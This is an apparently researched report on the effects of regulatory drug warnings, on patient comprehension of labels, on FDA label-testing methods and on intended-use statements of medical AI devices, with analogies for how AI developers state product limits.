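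use in period t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the warning, 0 before) + d × (periods since the warning)

In this equation, a is the starting level and b is the earlier trend. The warning's effect is measured by c, a sudden jump or drop, and d, a change in the slope. Lu and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2010 and left out the five quarters when the FDA was issuing its warnings. The table gives their estimates for late 2006, compared with what the earlier trend predicted.

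| Age group | Change in antidepressant use | Change per 100,000 people | Change in poisonings by psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | −31.0% | −696 | +21.7% |
| 18 to 29 | −24.3% | −1,216 | +33.7% |
| 30 to 64 | −14.5% | −1,621 | +5.2% (not significant) |

The warning covered only the youngest group at the time, since the FDA did not extend it to young adults until May 2007. The spillover to older patients was larger in absolute numbers than the percentages suggest, because there are more adults and they take far more antidepressants. Multiplying the estimates by the size of each group gives about 7,600 fewer adolescents on antidepressants in a quarter, 17,000 fewer young adults and 80,000 fewer people aged 30 to 64. By these estimates, more than nine in ten of the people who went without the drugs were outside the group the warning covered.

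That calculation depends on the assumption that use would have kept climbing as it did before 2003. Critics point out that prescribing to young people levelled off more than it plunged. For adolescents, the 31% figure means that about 1.6% were taking an antidepressant, compared with the roughly 2.2% predicted from the earlier trend. Still, the trend changed in all three age groups at the same time, and other studies of these warnings had also found a spillover to adults. O'Reilly describes the same pattern for antipsychotics. After the FDA warned in 2005 against giving them to people with dementia, doctors also prescribed them less often to patients without dementia and for approved uses.

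The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts after it added warnings to antidepressants, but they did not. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, found 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one of those had measured this monitoring, and it found no evidence of an increase. According to the American Pharmacists Association's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, doctors saw fewer than 5% of young patients as often as the FDA recommended, the same as before the warnings. Depression visits and diagnoses fell by 20% to 45% in some of the studies.

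### Whether the antidepressant warnings did harm

Lu and colleagues drew a more alarming conclusion from the last column of the table. They treated poisonings by psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts and concluded that attempts by young people rose as antidepressant use fell. They suggested one possible reason was that fewer depressed young people were getting treatment. The absolute increase was small, about 77 extra poisonings in one quarter among 2.5 million young people, and deaths by suicide did not change.

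Seven critical letters followed, according to The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014), and most of the criticism concerned the use of psychiatric drug poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) collect the objections in *Duty to Warn*. The measure misses around 60% of suicide attempts. In the study that Lu and colleagues cited to validate it, about 80% of such poisonings were real attempts in British Columbia, but only 67% were in the United States. Lu and colleagues reported the Canadian figure, although their own data were American. Five other sources of data showed no rise in attempts or deaths. Spielmans and colleagues also find it odd that fewer prescriptions would lead to more poisonings, because young people who are prescribed fewer psychiatric drugs have fewer of them at hand for an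 overdose.

Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) concede in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche* that the measure is imperfect. They argue that missing many attempts makes a change harder to detect but does not create one, and that poisonings rose abruptly at a date they had chosen in advance. This is a fair answer as long as the measure misses the same share of attempts every year. They had avoided the hospital codes for self-harm because the use of those codes varied over time, and nobody has shown that the codes for poisoning were used more consistently.

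Claims about deaths are even weaker. An influential 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in US youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. Spielmans and colleagues reply that the boxed warning came only in October 2004, that two years of data cannot establish a trend, and that the further rise Gibbons and colleagues predicted for 2005 did not happen. The 2024 review concludes that poisonings and suicide deaths increased after the warnings, but it relies on the same proxy for suicide attempts, and its conclusion about deaths conflicts with Lu and colleagues' findings.

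There is therefore good evidence that treatment fell, but whether the fall caused harm is not settled. Spielmans and colleagues take the trial results as proof that the warning was justified. But Lu and colleagues point out that a risk can be real without a warning reducing it, and their data show no fall in suicidal behaviour among young people after the warnings. Likewise, a developer who publishes a true limit should not assume that publishing it made anyone safer.

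The fall also did not last everywhere. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* covers the Netherlands and the UK from 2000 to 2010, when use of the main class of antidepressants doubled despite temporary dips around times of heavy news coverage. An article from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, cites a study of young people in five countries that found use dropped right after the warnings, then rose again in all five.

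Regulators have since tried to word their warnings so that people don't avoid the drugs unnecessarily. In its 2007 revision, the FDA urged doctors and the public to weigh the risk of the drugs against the risk of leaving depression untreated. Similarly, MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026), the UK regulator's October notice of a new boxed warning in patient leaflets, includes advice not to stop the medicine without first speaking to a professional. A statement of an AI product's limits could likewise name the uses that the limits do not affect.

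### Montelukast and the difference between new and existing users

Montelukast is a tablet for asthma and hay fever. Its label had carried warnings about depression and suicidal thoughts for years, but many doctors and patients did not know about the risk. Partly for that reason, the FDA decided in March 2020 to require a boxed warning. In it, the FDA advised doctors to decide case by case whether to prescribe the drug for asthma, and to prescribe it for hay fever only when other treatments had not helped.

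In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) applied an interrupted time series analysis to US insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022, covering roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients each month. Before the warning was added to montelukast, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not on the drug started it in a given month. That number fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, as soon as the warning was added, and it stayed down. The number of patients taking the drug fell gradually, from 160 per 1,000 at the outset to about 152 by the end of 2022, a drop of 5%.

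The two results are consistent because most people already on montelukast stayed on it, so the total shrank only as old users left and fewer new ones replaced them. Dusetzina and colleagues had found the same pattern across many drugs. A doctor starting a prescription has to make a decision anyway and can consider the warning then, whereas renewing one for a patient who feels well hardly involves a decision. Some doctors may also have reasoned, sensibly, that a patient who had taken montelukast for years without mood changes was unlikely to develop them now. This suggests that AI developers should state limits before customers build on a product, and should not rely on an updated document to change what existing customers do.

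The FDA added a boxed warning to montelukast even though studies disagree about whether the drug causes psychiatric effects. After the warning, use fell in every age group and at every level of disease severity. It fell more abruptly in children, perhaps because news coverage had focused on them. Shanmugam and colleagues infer that the FDA may find it hard to target a boxed warning at particular patients. Their study does not cover hay fever, for which the FDA gave more specific advice and doctors had many alternatives, so the warning may have had its largest effect on prescriptions they did not study.

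The COVID-19 pandemic complicates the comparison, because the first month after the warning was April 2020, when patients were being kept away from doctors. The researchers also looked at other asthma drugs that patients do not inhale. Use of those drugs kept rising, which suggests that the slow decline in montelukast was not simply a result of the pandemic. But the published comparison covers all users, so it does not show how much of the sudden drop in new users came from cancelled appointments. Cancelled appointments were probably not the whole cause, because new prescriptions had not recovered by 2022.

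### Restricting who can get the drug

For some drugs, the FDA goes beyond warnings. Since 2007 it has been able to require manufacturers to run a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The strictest programmes enforce limits by forbidding pharmacies to dispense the drug until the conditions are met.

Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has such a programme. A patient who could become pregnant must have a negative pregnancy test on record before the pharmacy can dispense each month's supply. Some pregnancies still occur, because the programme cannot make anyone use contraception.

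Clozapine, an antipsychotic for schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Under an FDA programme, doctors had to register and report blood counts, and pharmacies had to check the system before dispensing. This made the supply of the drug depend on the kind of monitoring that doctors had neglected when the FDA only recommended it for other antipsychotics. The paperwork also made it harder for very ill patients to get a drug for which many of them had no substitute. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 because it judged that the drug's benefits would outweigh its risk without it, and it expected patients to get the drug more easily. The boxed warning about white blood cells remains, but the FDA no longer enforces monitoring. Blood testing may well decline, since doctors have neglected monitoring advice before, although clozapine's prescribers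 have had decades to form the habit.

Good measurements of what a REMS adds to a warning are scarce. A milder form of REMS requires only that the patient sign a consent form. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* concerns one of these, for anaemia drugs that reduce the need for blood transfusions in cancer patients but raise the risk of blood clots and death. According to its introduction, no earlier analysis had reported how use changed after this kind of consent process. The drugs also had boxed warnings, so the effects of the warnings and the consent process are hard to separate.

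In March 2000, after reports of 80 deaths from disturbed heart rhythms, the FDA announced that marketing of cisapride would stop. *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)*, from the US consumer group Public Citizen, cites 23 further deaths reported since the start of that year and asks for faster action. Withdrawal protected patients whom five years of warnings had not protected, but it also took the drug away from patients with no contraindication, who were the large majority at two of Smalley's three sites.

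### What the successful warnings had in common

Dusetzina and her colleagues concluded that the most effective warnings were simple, specific and repeated, and concerned drugs that had an alternative. Rosiglitazone fits this well, since a worried doctor could switch the patient to another diabetes drug. Montelukast fits only partly, since doctors often prescribe it to asthma patients whom earlier treatments have failed, which may be one reason so few existing users stopped. Deployers can more easily heed an AI limit if the developer names a substitute in the same sentence, such as a slower mode with approvals or a different tool for databases.

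A specific instruction was clearly not enough by itself. "Do not combine cisapride with these drugs" is about as specific as a warning can be, and doctors took years to follow it. Repeating the warning seems to have helped with cisapride, but repeated advice to monitor patients had little additional effect, probably because monitoring adds a task to every later visit, whereas switching drugs takes one decision.

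News coverage may have affected prescribing more than the label did. Newspapers and television networks covered the antidepressant warnings heavily, often with individual stories and headlines much starker than the FDA's text. When the FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults in 2007, Lu and colleagues saw no further abrupt fall in that group's use of the drugs. Either the label text added little without the publicity, or the earlier scare had already deterred everyone likely to be deterred. Lu and colleagues also cite a success, in which prominent news reports greatly reduced aspirin use in children and helped eliminate Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness. Publicity strengthens a warning's effect, but the regulator does not control whom it reaches, and the publicity probably contributed to the spillover.

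Even these patterns do not predict much. Shanmugam and colleagues cite studies in which boxed warnings had no measurable effect on prescribing of bupropion, an antidepressant, or on the use of the painkiller tramadol around operations. Doctors prescribed fewer fluoroquinolone antibiotics after a warning about nerve damage, but a later warning about tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, had no such effect. By contrast, *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports a 38% fall in the use of varenicline, which helps people to stop smoking, among patients in Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because smoking is so deadly, a fall this large may have led to more deaths.

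Caleb Alexander, who directed the Dusetzina review, suggested that the FDA copy drug companies, which identify the doctors who prescribe the most and aim their messages at those doctors. An AI developer that hosts its own model can often see which customers have switched off an approval step, and can likewise write only to them.

### Why these studies cannot isolate the wording

The simplest design compares a drug's use before and after a warning. Suppose that 100 patients in every 1,000 take a drug and that the number is already falling by 1 a month. A year after a warning, the number will be 88 even if no doctor has read it, and a simple comparison would show a 12% reduction that the warning did not cause. Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice*, reviewed studies of both designs and found that those with a proper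 interrupted time series reported more mixed effects than the before-and-after comparisons. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, on a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, also cautions that studies which ignore the existing trend may overestimate the effect. Smalley and colleagues used a simple before-and-after comparison, but they found almost no change, so an inflated effect is not the main worry there.

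An interrupted time series accounts for the existing trend but not for other events in the same month, such as a pandemic or a shift in a competitor's marketing. Even a perfect one would measure the combined effect of everything that came with the warning, including the sentence on the label, the box, the letters to doctors, the headlines and the new caution of hospital lawyers.

*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) studied British warnings from 2004 and 2009 about the same drugs and the same patient group, elderly people with dementia. This is about as close a match as past warnings offer. But the two warnings differed in distribution as well as content, and they were issued five years apart, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of content on prescribing.

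To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to randomly assign similar doctors to receive different versions of a warning at the same time. The FDA cannot easily do that with a label, because every doctor in the country gets the same one. The interviews about the skin cream imiquimod varied the wording, but recorded only what doctors said they would do. An AI developer could send different versions of a limits statement to different customers and then check their settings.

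## Whether readers understand drug warnings

Researchers have to show people a warning and ask them about it to find out whether they understand it, because insurance claims don't record this. Most of this research concerns patients, who read the stickers on pill bottles or the boxes of non-prescription drugs without a doctor present.

### Stickers and bottle labels

US pharmacies put small coloured warning stickers on prescription bottles. Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, tested eight common stickers on 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Louisiana. An interviewer showed each sticker at its actual size and asked, "what does this label mean to you?" A reply counted as correct only if it covered every part of the message. A second rater, who did not know how well the patient could read, checked the scores,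 and an expert panel settled the unclear cases. Each patient also took a short test of reading level, scored in US school grades.

| Sticker (the last one shortened) | Correct, 6th grade or below | Correct, 7th to 8th grade | Correct, 9th grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
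| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| No dairy products, antacids or iron within 1 hour | 0% | 6% | 14% |

The middle group did about as well as the best readers on most stickers, and no group did well on those with several steps. Hard words made stickers much harder to understand, but easy words did not guarantee understanding. A standard formula for reading difficulty rates "For external use only" at first-grade level, yet 92% of the weakest readers got it wrong. Davis and colleagues suspect this is because the sticker gives no instruction about what to do.

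Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy*, examined the replies of the 74 weakest readers in the same sample. Some thought the sticker meant "use extreme caution", apparently because they recognised the start of "external" and guessed "extreme". Others relied on the picture, which they thought meant that the medicine was radioactive. A few took "do not chew or crush" to mean the opposite and said they would chew the pill so that it dissolved. Of the 74, 31 thought the colours had a meaning, with red for danger and blue, white or green for mere recommendations.

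Readers did poorly on the longer stickers partly because the scoring was strict. Someone who answered "put in refrigerator" failed the sticker about refrigerating, shaking and discarding, even though the answer was partly right. If readers mention each of the three parts 60% of the time, independently, only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) will mention all three, which is what the best readers scored. Readers who failed may therefore still have known to refrigerate the medicine. But the result does suggest that when a sentence contains three conditions, most readers will take away only one or two.

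In a second study that year, Davis, Wolf and other colleagues showed 395 patients at clinics in Louisiana, Michigan and Chicago the bottles of five common drugs and asked how they would take each one. About 46% misunderstood at least one of the five, according to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, as did 38% of the patients with adequate literacy. The figure was 63% among those with low literacy, according to MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Label Comprehension*. Most patients (91%) understood "Take one tablet by mouth once each day", but they made more mistakes when an instruction contained more numbers.

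Patients could often repeat an instruction that they could not carry out, as Wolf describes in Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Study Finds Many Patients Don't Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006). Even weak readers could read "two tablets twice daily" back to the interviewer. But when the researchers asked patients to count out a day's pills, only 35% of those with low literacy produced the right number, compared with 63% with marginal literacy and 80% with adequate literacy, according to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*. The most common wrong answer was two pills instead of four. Wolf concluded that having patients repeat their instructions to a nurse or doctor may not prevent mistakes. A ticked box marked "I have read the limitations" is even weaker evidence that a deployer can follow them.

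The clinics mostly served poor patients, and the researchers did not check whether anyone took the wrong dose at home. In an editorial that MDedge summarises, Dean Schillinger objected that poor eyesight or failing memory and attention could explain some of the errors that Davis and her colleagues attributed to literacy. He still considered the labels a problem, and wrote that patients at a typical practice might do worse because they are older and take more drugs.

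Educated people can still misunderstand drug information. A 2022 Korean study, *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, tested 375 adults, 71% of whom had a college-level education. They did not understand 20% of the words on non-prescription labels, and technical terms such as "cyanosis" and "enteric coating" were the least understood. They misunderstood only about 9% of prescription instructions and pictograms. Most deployers of AI systems can read well, but they may also struggle with an evaluator's jargon.

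Better wording generally helps, though not every trial has found a gain. Wolf, Davis and Bass (2010), in *Improving prescription drug warnings to promote patient comprehension*, found that simpler text raised comprehension and that redesigned icons helped weak readers further. But *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (2021), a review of label wording, includes a pilot trial with 76 hospital patients in which instructions such as "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening" did not do significantly better overall than "Take two twice daily". The clearer version did help the patients who said they found instructions hard to understand, and the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit for the rest.

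### How the FDA has makers test a label

Someone who buys a drug off the shelf has no doctor to explain it, so US law requires the label to use terms that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand. The FDA sometimes makes a company show that people understand the label before it can sell the drug without a prescription. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (FDA, 2010) describes the method the agency recommends.

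1. The company lists the messages that matter most for safe use. For each of the main ones it sets a target in advance, such as 85% of people understanding it. The target should reflect how much harm a misunderstanding could do.
2. It recruits a broad sample, including people who do not want the drug, and gives everyone a reading test. Years of schooling will not do as a substitute. The sample must include enough weak readers for the company to report their results separately.
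3. Interviewers ask people to apply the label to invented cases. Sally is pregnant and would like to take the drug; is that okay or not okay? They then ask why, because someone who guesses will be right half the time.
4. The company compares the share of correct answers with the target. The label passes on a message only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target.
5. The company uses the wrong answers, recorded word for word, to decide what to rewrite.

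Under the fourth step, a label can score above the target and still fail. Suppose the target is 85% and 400 people take part. If 88% answer correctly, the confidence interval runs from about 84.8% to 91.2%, and the label fails because the lower end is below 85%. At 89% it passes. With only 100 participants, 89% would fail too, so a company cannot count on a small study to get a doubtful label through.

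The guidance also covers questions that would make a label seem better understood than it is. If "talk to a doctor" is an option in a multiple-choice question, people who don't know the answer will pick it because it sounds responsible. A test of whether deployers understand a limit would have the same problem with an option like "consult your security team".

Even a sound test of this kind gives a best case, because participants have the label in front of them and may look at it while they answer. The test does not measure whether people would notice a warning or bother to read it. A label can also pass the test on every message even though many people miss at least one. If 90% of readers understand each of five messages, independently of the others, only 59% will understand all five. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same people tend to make several of the mistakes.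 In the study of five pill bottles, about 19% of all answers were wrong. If those errors had been spread at random, 65% of patients would have made at least one, but only 46% did.

### Understanding a warning and choosing wrongly

The FDA does not let companies use comprehension results as evidence of what people will do. It has two other kinds of study to provide that evidence.

| Study | What participants do | What it leaves open |
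|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Apply the label to invented people | Whether they apply it to themselves |
| Self-selection | Say whether the drug is right for them | Whether they go on to use it, and use it correctly |
| Actual use | Use the drug as they would without a prescription | Less, though it is still a study |

For the middle one, FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends recruiting extra people who should not take the drug and then sorting the answers into four groups. With invented figures for a drug that diabetics must avoid, the result might look like this:

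| | Drug suits them (900 people) | Diabetic (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | 810 | 40 |
| Chose not to | 90 | 60 |

The company could report that 870 of the 1,000 people (87%) chose correctly, that 810 of the 850 who chose the drug (95%) were right to, or that 60% of the diabetics stayed away. The FDA accepts any of these as the main result, depending on the danger of greatest concern, but the company has to choose before the study starts and discuss its choice with the agency. Here only the third result would reveal that 40% of the diabetics wrongly chose the drug. But an evaluator who looked only at the diabetics would miss the over-avoiders, the 90 people who turned down a drug that suited them.

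Some people understand a warning and still make the wrong choice. The FDA gives the example of a 54-year-old who picks a drug labelled for people of 55 and over. He says he knows the age limit but thinks the drug will be fine because his birthday is within a month. The agency lets a company count this as a correct choice if the company said in advance that it would, since the harm is negligible. A diabetic who decided that a warning didn't apply to him because his diabetes was mild would be making the same kind of exception, and he would also pass a comprehension test. Egelman and colleagues saw the same gap between understanding and actual behaviour with their browser pop-up.

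Engineers who switch off an approval step may likewise know the limit well but have a reason to think it does not apply this time. If so, clearer wording will not help much, but explaining what goes wrong when people make exceptions might.

### A table of benefits and harms

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, have argued that the main problem with drug information is what it leaves out. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) uses the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also add to antidepressants. One magazine advertisement gave no figures on how well the drug works, and listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, alongside headache and nausea. In the trials, 25% of patients on the drug had akathisia, compared with 4% on placebo. The average benefit was 3 points on a 60-point depression scale.

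Their alternative is the drug facts box, a single page with a table that shows the chance of each important outcome with and without the drug. They and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomised trials published in 2009, and Wiencke describes the trials in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. Both trials used real drug data under made-up names. One group saw advertisements for two drugs with a facts box for each, and the other saw the advertisements with the usual small-print summary of risks. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, the heartburn trial had 231 participants and the trial of two heart drugs had 219, all aged 35 to 70, and they answered by mail.

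| Outcome | With facts box | With usual summary |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew how much a heart drug cut the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |

These effects are very large for research on warnings. In the heart trial, 65% of people without the box overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

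But the comparison favored the table. The usual summary does not say how well a drug works, so the control group could not have looked up the answers. Because only one group was given figures, the trials cannot show how much the table itself contributed. A control group given the same figures in a paragraph of prose would have shown that. The participants were also making hypothetical choices. Schwartz and Woloshin declare that they co-founded and own shares in a company, Informulary.

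The FDA at first doubted that the public could understand such data. The trials are convincing evidence that people can, and an earlier study of 203 people found that 97% could read percentages correctly from the table. The agency still said it needed another three to five years to study the idea, which Schwartz and Woloshin thought was far too long.

### Telling people what nobody knows

A later experiment comes closer to testing the effect of stating what a claim does not cover. Schwartz and Woloshin asked 2,944 US adults to choose between two cholesterol drugs and between two heartburn drugs. One cholesterol drug had reduced heart attacks, while the other had only lowered cholesterol. The heartburn drugs worked equally well, but one was new and the other had been on sale for eight years. One group of participants got no explanation. A second read briefly that lower cholesterol does not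 always mean fewer heart attacks, and that it takes time to establish that a new drug is safe. A third got the same explanations plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that the explanation raised the share of people who chose the proven cholesterol drug from 59% to 71%, and the share who chose the older heartburn drug from 34% to 53%. Adding the advice changed neither figure, so people apparently needed the explanation more than the advice.

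Many participants also started with a false idea of what approval means. About 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Customers who hear that an AI system has passed a safety evaluation may make a similar assumption. A short statement can correct it, but not for everyone. After reading the explanation, 47% of participants still chose the new heartburn drug. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes as a limitation that the choices were hypothetical.

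In a report on how Americans decide about a new drug, Cherla, a doctoral student, found that some uncertainties sway people more than others. Learning that the drug's approval rested on an unvalidated stand-in for real benefit had the largest effect of those tested, shifting decisions by 14.6 percentage points. Learning that the size of the benefit was uncertain shifted them by 12 points. Even the larger shift suggests that most people would have decided the same way without the information, so a developer who needs nearly every deployer to change course should not rely on this kind of disclosure.

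### Labels that list everything

The facts box works partly by leaving things out, but professional labels have come to include more. Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* reports on a study by Jon Duke and colleagues (2011), who used software to count the side effects listed on 5,602 US drug labels. The median label listed 49, but a minority of very long labels raised the average to about 70. One in ten listed more than 150, and the longest listed 525. Newer drugs had more listed side effects than older ones, and the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs had more than the rest.

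The FDA's 2006 guidelines discouraged "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event", but Duke and colleagues found no sign that they had reduced what the researchers call over-warning. The labels they studied were from December 2009, so the guidelines had had only a few years to work. The researchers also counted entries without testing any readers, so the study shows that the lists are long but does not show that doctors miss things because of them. Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo, two pharmacists who commented on the study, wanted tests of whether doctors understand and can use the labels.

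Wolf counted about 120 possible warnings and instructions for the stickers on pill bottles. She found that many had little evidence behind them and that there was no process for deciding which ones a bottle should carry.

Liability is a common explanation for the long lists. If adding a rare side effect to a label lowers the chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one in a thousand, the entry is worth $5,000 to the drug's maker and costs almost nothing to print. Each extra entry makes the important ones a little harder to find, but the harm to any one reader is too small to prompt a complaint.

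Drug makers reply that they write long lists of warnings because a court can punish them for leaving one out but not for including too many. This is mostly right, because a patient whose doctor overlooked a serious warning at number 43 in a list of 70 would have great difficulty proving that the other 69 were to blame. The argument is a weaker defence of how makers arrange the list. A company can mention every effect and still put the common and dangerous ones first, with their frequencies, which the Abilify advertisement failed to do.

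Fear of lawsuits also does not make a label complete. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *New cancer drug approvals*, found that the FDA told clinicians about less than half of the important uncertainties in the clinical trials of cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022. A drug maker has a strong reason to list a rare rash, but much less reason to say that nobody knows whether the drug helps patients live longer. AI developers have the same incentives, so even a long list of limitations may omit the one a deployer most needs.

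## Intended-use statements of medical AI products

Most AI developers decide for themselves which limits to publish, but makers of medical AI have less freedom. In the US and the European Union, software used to look for disease in a scan usually counts as a medical device, and its maker must state what the product is for before selling it. This intended-use statement is AI's closest equivalent to the indication on a drug label. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the AI devices with FDA clearance are in radiology.

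Clearing a medical AI device generally requires less evidence than approving a drug. Most AI devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to run a new trial of whether patients benefit, so a doctor who stays within the intended use may still be relying on weak evidence.

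### How a product drifts from its intended use

EU law takes a device's intended purpose from the maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. International standards list the details to cover, such as the disease, body part, patients, users, setting, and how the software works, including the input it needs.

*How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) collects intended-use statements, including one for a product that uses a brain MRI scan to estimate whether a person has a low or high risk of having Alzheimer's dementia or developing it within 24 months. The statement says the product is for people at risk, on a neurologist's recommendation, and that its users should be neurologists or radiologists who specialise in the brain. If they add results from a neuropsychological examination, it must have taken place within a month of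 the scan. A family doctor who ran the software on a healthy patient, or added examination results from last year, would be outside the intended use, but the output might look the same as it would for a use within it.

Stroke triage software analyses brain scans and alerts the stroke team when it detects a suspected large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. It is intended to help doctors decide which scans to look at first, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The intended-use text of one such product, ContaCT, which Innolitics reproduces, states that doctors should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis".

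In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know the intended use of software that looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, warns that a patient may have a blockage even if the software raises no alert, and that some products do not check all of the brain's arteries. Doctors who rely on the software for a diagnosis could miss a stroke or treat it too late.

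Suppose the software flags 90 of every 100 blockages (an invented figure). If a radiologist reads every scan, the ten patients it misses wait longer but still have a good chance of a correct diagnosis. If the stroke team assumes that no alert means no blockage, those ten may go untreated. The error rate is the same in both cases, but only the first is within the software's intended use.

The letter does not report how many hospitals made this mistake or how many patients were harmed. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* quotes a physician who suggests that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. BioWorld's report on the letter points out that clinicians are as free to use these products off-label as they are with drugs, so the FDA could only remind them.

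### Incomplete and contradictory statements

In March 2022, van Leeuwen and her colleagues asked 87 companies for the intended-use statements of their radiology products with a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. Companies rarely published these statements at the time. The researchers received 157, removed duplicates and statements for discontinued products, and checked the remaining 139 for six elements from the international standards.

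| Element | What it should tell the user | Statements that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating principle | What goes in, what the software does and what comes out | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | Where in the body the software applies | 115 (83%) |
| Medical indication | Which disease or condition it is for | 89 (64%) |
| User | Which profession and training it assumes | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | Which ages and conditions it covers | 29 (21%) |
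| Use environment | Which clinical setting and equipment it needs | 24 (17%) |

Only seven statements had all six elements, and 78 had three or fewer. One read, in full, "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A hospital cannot tell from this whether the product is suitable for a child's broken wrist. When a statement does not mention patients, it is unclear which patients the product would be off-label for.

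Fifty-six statements contained a disclaimer, and van Leeuwen and colleagues judged that 13 of these disclaimers contradicted what the company claimed its product does. One company wrote that its software lists suspected findings on a chest X-ray and shows where they are, but also that it is not for use as a diagnostic device. A radiologist can hardly follow both parts. Companies probably write such disclaimers to limit their liability while keeping the claim that sells the product. Seven of the 13 are debatable, however, because the companies told users to act according to the standard of care, which might just be a reminder to look at the scan as well.

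The study checked only whether each element was present, so a vague statement could still get full marks. The companies supplied the statements themselves, and those for the 46 products whose makers did not reply may well have been worse.

These results describe the market in September 2022, when 107 of the 139 products still had certificates under an older EU directive. The newer regulation did not clearly lead to better statements. Of the 32 products certified under it, 31% named the patient population, compared with 18% of the older group, but only 53% named the disease, compared with 67%. The UK regulator, the MHRA, also found that intended purposes were commonly vague, and published advice on writing them.

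### Whether to warn doctors or block the software

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians in the Netherlands and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians wanted to be able to compare the patient in front of them with those in the training data. One asked for concrete exclusion criteria, such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30.

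The interviewers showed each participant three descriptions of the same model, each in a different format. Participants preferred the first page of Model Facts, a summary for clinicians that borrows from the drug facts box, and liked the model card least. But Model Facts left out the number of patients in the training data, which clinicians considered crucial. The interviewers always showed the formats in the same order, which may have affected the ranking.

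Many of the AI experts said that developers underuse the sections on limits, do not highlight them and fill them in too vaguely. They explained, plausibly, that developers without much clinical background find it hard to judge which limits matter. They wanted to write these sections with clinicians and use practice sessions to find likely misuses.

The experts thought it would be safest to build the limits into the software, for example by blocking predictions for patients outside the scope. Clinicians were divided. One pointed out that some people in their 60s function like people over 70 or 80, while some 72-year-olds do better than their age suggests, and thought clinicians should make this judgement. Some doubted that colleagues would read or respect pop-up warnings, and expected people to skip or forget disclaimers.

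The clinician's argument about age is only partly convincing. A doctor may know that a patient is unusually fit for 72 without knowing whether the model is accurate for such patients, especially if the model receives only the number 72. However, Whitney and colleagues argue that completely banning off-label use of imaging AI could deprive patients of benefits.

Blocking works best for limits that software can check, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner. It would not have solved the problem with the stroke software, because the scans could be within its scope. The mistake was in what doctors did when they did or did not receive an alert. A hospital could deal with that by making sure a radiologist reads every scan by a deadline.

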